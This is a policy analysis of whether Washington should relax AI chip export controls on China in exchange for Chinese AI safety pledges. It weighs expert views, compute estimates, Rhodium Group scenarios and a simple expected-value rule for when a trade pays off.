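A control's denial value can differ greatly from its bargaining value. If a ban hurts Chinese companies but Chinese officials are willing to accept the shortage, it has high denial value and almost no bargaining value. If Beijing itself keeps a foreign chip out of China, an American ban on the same chip has little value of either kind.

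A trade benefits Washington only if Beijing's pledge is worth more to Washington than withholding the chips. Beijing will agree only if access to the chips is worth more to it than what it gives up by making the pledge. A large offer from Beijing is therefore not enough to justify a trade, because Beijing might offer a great deal for chips that would help its military, the same chips Washington has the most reason to withhold. If chips mattered only to the military rivalry, America would lose whatever China gained, so a deal could work only if the pledge helped Washington more than it hurt Beijing. A pledge to prevent AI accidents might meet that test, since Beijing does not want accidents either.

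### The case against any relaxation

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, starts from the total computing power each country's chipmakers can produce, which depends on the quality and number of their chips. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he estimated that Huawei would make about 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions about its production capacity. He said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's best and, based on Huawei's own product plans, would be 17 times worse in two years.

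Suppose for simplicity that each company made only its best chip. At a quality gap of five, a 4 percent share means Huawei makes one chip for every five of Nvidia's. If the gap grew to 17 and that ratio stayed the same, Huawei's share would fall to about 1.2 percent. To stay at 4 percent, Huawei would have to make about two chips for every three of Nvidia's.

Feith puts the present gap at five to eight times and says it could reach 17 times by 2027. His figures also come from published data and roadmaps, so they are not independent confirmation. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from October 2025, McGuire said he expected the gap to widen because Huawei is probably stuck with a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which TSMC introduced in 2018, and so cannot easily fit more transistors on a chip. According to Brookings, Huawei claims it can get around this with a new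 design that stacks chips, which it says will match TSMC's planned 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031.

McGuire compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's newest, which the United States does not sell to China. The H200 is older, and Huawei's 910C reaches about three-quarters of the H200's peak speed. The widening gap is therefore a stronger argument against selling Blackwell chips than against selling H200s.

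McGuire also thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless the United States supplied it. Being a few months behind would then hurt China more than it does today. He argues that with a lead of 18 to 24 months, the United States would stay ahead even if Chinese companies put AI to use faster.

If he is right, even someone who favours a trade should wait, because the controls would slow China more each year and Beijing should be willing to concede more to escape them.

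Jake Sullivan's view that strong controls should not be negotiable rests entirely on the value of denying China the chips. A control that Washington will never relax cannot persuade Beijing to do anything, a drawback Sullivan may be happy to accept. But Beijing would also gain nothing by threatening to withhold rare earths until the controls came down. That protection is hard to restore now that Washington has relaxed its limits on the H20 and H200.

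Anthropic set out its position in *2028* (2026), which it published on 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing. It wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments and believes they have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. The memo describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead. In the other, Chinese developers are about level with American ones, and authoritarian governments shape how the world uses AI. Anthropic proposes doing more to keep restricted chips from Chinese developers.

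The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Chinese models compete with its own at much lower prices, but neither point shows that its argument is wrong.

Rhodium Group connects this argument to safety. If AI that can improve itself is dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast it is developed, the United States can accept such limits only if something slows China too. Chip controls do that without China's consent. Trading them for a Chinese pledge to slow down would make sense only if the pledge held China back about as much and as reliably.

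### Rebuilding allied controls

Washington could stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but controls on chipmaking equipment depend on other governments. The most important chipmaking equipment China imports is immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon by shining light through a thin layer of water. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China bought roughly 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the immersion machines that ASML exported. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, calls lithography the hardest part of chipmaking for China to reproduce. If imports continued at that rate, China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade.

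The United States introduced its broad controls in October 2022. Japan's matching rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, so the allies took about ten months to follow. In that time, China could import about 75 machines at a rate of 90 a year. Rebuilding the controls after a failed trade would probably take longer, because Japanese and Dutch companies would have won back Chinese customers and their governments would have seen the United States reverse its policy.

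Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that American reversals already disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Even without a deal, these allies have not gone as far as Washington would like, as the 90 machines a year show. These are good reasons not to include equipment in a deal. They apply much less to renting compute to China or selling it finished Nvidia chips, because the United States could stop either with little allied help.

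### The reply that leverage wastes away

Chinese chipmakers are taking over their home market. The bank UBS estimates that they could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Huawei alone had a fifth of the market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. If these trends continue, Beijing will soon have little reason to make AI commitments in exchange for American chips.

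Chinese suppliers' market share can mislead because it rises when imports fall. If both governments stopped all imports, Chinese companies would have 100 percent of the market even if they made very few chips. In October 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese-designed chips amounted to about a million H100-equivalents, and that Chinese companies rented almost another million in Southeast Asia. The United States had more than 30 million. Chinese suppliers could therefore win 90 percent of their home market while China still had only a small fraction of America's compute.

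The production problems are serious too. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and is expanding slowly, partly because it has trouble getting advanced machines. The same article predicts that the November rule on rentals will hurt China badly over the next year but says the controls "won't work for ever".

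Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls to get an agreement on AI safety. His main argument is that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones after more than three years of controls. He thinks a gap of that size matters less than how quickly companies put AI to use. Hindustan Times also puts the gap at about six months.

China was still getting around the controls when it built those models. The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly a quarter of China's compute comes from rentals abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. The six-month gap therefore reflects leaky controls and is weak evidence of what strict ones would do.

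ChinaTalk has estimated how much the November rule's limits on rentals would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which are large enough for frontier training. Each additional 10 percentage points of Chinese rentals that the rule stops would add a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The headline figure of six months therefore corresponds to stopping about half the rentals. The actual delay would depend heavily on enforcement, since the rule exempts commercial recommender systems and a Chinese company might describe other work as recommendation. The gap between American and Chinese models would also grow less than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models.

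Chatham House doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, mainly because developers can get more from the same chips by improving their algorithms and model designs. DeepSeek, for example, released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. McGuire replies that DeepSeek's claimed costs were far too low and that the true figure was probably nearer $500 million. American developers can also adopt most efficiency gains, and they have more chips to use them on. Better algorithms therefore let China train a model of a given ability sooner, which matters for weapons or cyberattacks, but they do not necessarily help it catch up.

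Castro (2026), who heads a think tank with corporate funders, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have sped up the development of China's own chip industry. He reasons that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses on technology that Washington may withdraw, so they invest in alternatives. This argument explains the past better than it supports relaxing the controls now, because Castro also notes that Chinese agencies often oppose returning to American suppliers even when Washington eases the rules.

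### Beijing's refusal of the H200

The H200 is the best test of how much Beijing would pay for American chips. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought any, according to Brookings. The commentary gives four explanations:

- Chinese officials care more about building a strong chip industry than about having the best AI models this year.
- They expect Washington to cut off the H200 as it cut off the H20.
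- They think Chinese companies can manage without it. DeepSeek, for example, adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.
- They judge success by how widely the economy uses AI, and somewhat weaker models may be good enough for that.

In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while its own network, UnionPay, was still weak. It lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, gave Mastercard a licence in 2020, and Mastercard processed its first domestic payment there in 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as the foreign networks. If Beijing treats chips the same way, it will welcome American suppliers only once it no longer needs them. But falling behind in military AI would be much riskier for China than having shoppers use a weaker card network for years.

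Some H200s have reached China since May. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities to train models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each.

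Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October covers every licensed product of the H200's generation, as Financial Express points out, so it does not show how many H200s were sold. In October 2025 an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market. At that price $2.4 billion would buy roughly 64,000 chips, though Nvidia's licensed prices may have been quite different. That estimate would fit with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each. It is about 7 percent of the nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, Washington approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

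AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by 17 November Nvidia had stopped the shipments and left them out of its sales forecast. In early December Hindustan Times still reported that China had in effect blocked imports, although the chips in Hong Kong could trickle in and ease the shortage.

Chinese companies behave very differently from their government and are still seeking American chips. By the end of October the price of an H200 server on the unofficial market had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Brookings concluded in June that American companies had no market share left in Chinese AI chips and no prospect of regaining their dominance.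 The claim about market share was out of date within six months, though the one about dominance may prove right.

The controls therefore look valuable for denying China chips, since companies pay three times as much for chips they cannot easily get. They look much less valuable for bargaining, because Beijing permits American chips mainly for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and only in small numbers. An offer of more H200s would probably secure a small pledge at most.

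### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

The table shows the Rhodium Group scenarios' figures for 2027 beside those for 2030. In the permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers, while in the strict one Washington polices rentals and smuggling. Each figure is the ratio of the compute the United States would have installed to the compute all Chinese companies could use.

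| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the permissive policy, the American lead peaks in 2027 and then shrinks, however well Chinese factories do. Under the strict policy, enforcement raises the 2027 lead from 6 times to 12 times, and after that the lead depends mostly on how well Chinese factories do.

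In the 2027 column, strict enforcement leaves China with about 42 percent less compute, relative to the United States, than the permissive policy does. By 2030 the difference is about 40 to 70 percent, depending on Chinese production. America's lead may shrink, but on these figures the controls do not become less effective at denying China compute before 2030.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much American access would be worth to Beijing. Moving from the strict policy to the permissive one would multiply China's relative compute by 1.7 in 2027. In 2030 the multiple would be 1.7 if Chinese production had grown quickly and 3.4 if it had grown slowly. The 2030 multiples overstate the immediate effect of a policy change that year, because the permissive scenario assumes years of open rentals. But rented data centres can open to new customers much faster than China can build factories.

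The scenarios describe whole packages of measures, so they do not isolate the effect of any single concession. Neither scenario includes a Chinese promise on AI safety.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House would keep Washington from committing to either, while Beijing would continue its drive for self-reliance. A muddle would be bad for both a trade and denial, because Washington would give up some of its lead without getting a pledge in return.

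### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, would keep chip access separate from AI safety talks. They want American and Chinese specialists to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, without either side trading concessions. They specifically reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models, and they don't want Washington to use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

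The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure wise, and would tell the other about it. Such a promise needs no enforcement, and neither government gives up anything it would want back, so the irreversibility argument does not apply.

MacCarthy and Schonander base their case partly on the Geneva talks of May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Putting chips on the agenda would invite the same drift. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also wants them kept out of the safety talks. He would go further than MacCarthy and Schonander in the talks themselves, seeking agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, modestly, American AI.

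Rivals have cooperated before while keeping their other restrictions in place. McGuire mentions that the United States quietly worked with the Russians on devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Both governments wanted to stop theft and unauthorised launches. The incident channel of September 2026 was also set up without any American concession on chips.

Separate talks can produce only what each government already wants to do. China might test whether models can help people make biological weapons, because it fears terrorists too. But it has no similar interest in capping its training runs while it is behind, or in stopping its companies from publishing weights when free models win them users around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit for now and think the two sides could discuss red lines and release restrictions later, after building some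 trust.

Mallaby doubts that the subjects can be kept apart so neatly. He thinks Washington gave up a chance to work with China on keeping powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states when it chose in 2022 to treat China as the main danger. McGuire answered that managing the technology jointly would have been far riskier than holding a large American lead, and that Beijing sees arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. Events since then partly support both views, since Beijing has agreed to talk about AI with the controls in place, but only about the easier subjects.

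### Which facts decide the dispute

**How fast China replaces foreign chips.** Once China can make the chips it needs, the controls will no longer slow it much, and Beijing will have little reason to make commitments in exchange for their removal. This erosion of leverage is a reason to trade soon only if the trade is already worth making. If the trade would be bad today, it would still be bad later, though the loss would be smaller.

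If very powerful AI is near, denying China chips becomes more valuable to people who mainly fear that China will gain an irreversible lead. Others mainly fear that a laboratory in either country will lose control of its system or publish one that helps terrorists, and for them a near date makes a Chinese safety pledge more valuable. Two people who both expect very powerful AI by 2028 can therefore disagree completely about the trade. Mallaby doubts that self-improving AI will end the race suddenly, because he thinks companies such as law firms will need a long time to adopt it safely, so he worries less about what China would do with more chips.

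Washington could not rely on a pledge it had no way to check. Anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published its model weights, but a secret training run could escape notice.

A simple rule combines these facts. Let *V* be what the pledge is worth to Washington each year if China keeps it, *k* the chance that China does keep it, and *D* the denial value that Washington gives up each year by relaxing the controls. Trading is worthwhile when

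*k* × *V* > *D*

The next table applies the rule to two cases with invented numbers.

| | Case for waiting | Case for trading early |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pledge | A cap on training runs | No publication of the most capable models' weights |
| American concession | H200s sold outright | Rented compute |
| Value of the pledge if kept (*V*) | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that China keeps it (*k*) | 50% now | 95% |
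| Denial value given up (*D*) | 6 | 3 |
| Washington's yearly gain from trading now | −2 | 4.6 |
| China's self-supply | 20%, rising 5 points a year | 20%, rising 20 points a year |

### When waiting is right

In the first case the cap on training would be very useful, but inspectors cannot yet find hidden data centres, so Washington sees only a 50% chance that China would comply. A trade now would lose 2 a year.

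Suppose two years of work on inspections raise the chance to 90 percent. The pledge is then worth 7.2 a year to Washington, more than the 6 it gives up. China's self-supply has reached only 30 percent, below the 44 percent at which China abandons its pledge in the earlier model, so Beijing still has good reason to sign. By waiting, Washington has avoided two years of losses and kept the offer open.

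Waiting also protects Washington against surprises such as self-improving AI arriving in the second year. If Washington had already made the trade, the H200s would be running in China by then and *D* might be far higher than 6. The case for waiting weakens if inspections make no progress, because the trade would then never become worth making. Washington would then be keeping the controls for their denial value, as Sullivan recommends.

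### When trading early is right

In the second case, Washington can check on any day whether China is keeping its pledge, and it can end the rentals if China breaks it. The trade gains 4.6 in the first year. But China's chip industry is growing fast, and Beijing will soon no longer need the rentals.

Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the pledge costs China 4 a year and a full year of American access is worth 10 to China. China then keeps the pledge while it supplies less than about 56 percent of its own needs. It supplies 20 percent in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third. If Washington trades now, it gets two years of the pledge, worth about 9 in total after subtracting what it gives up. If it waits until the third year, it gets nothing. The deal also requires some doubt about when China will stop needing the rentals, because a date both sides could foresee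 would act as a known last delivery.

A two-year pause in the publication of new Chinese model weights could be worth having even if publication resumed afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it has since shared the model with about 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them strengthen their systems, according to Brookings. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model before those organisations had finished, attackers could use it to find the same flaws. A delay would give hospitals, banks and software companies time to fix them, and Washington would keep that benefit after the deal ended.

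The second case also assumes that Beijing wants the rentals. There is some evidence that it does, since it kept H200s out of China but threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted rented chips. But ChinaTalk suggests that Xi might not mind the restriction, because it also pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. If he does not mind, rented compute has little more bargaining value than the H200.
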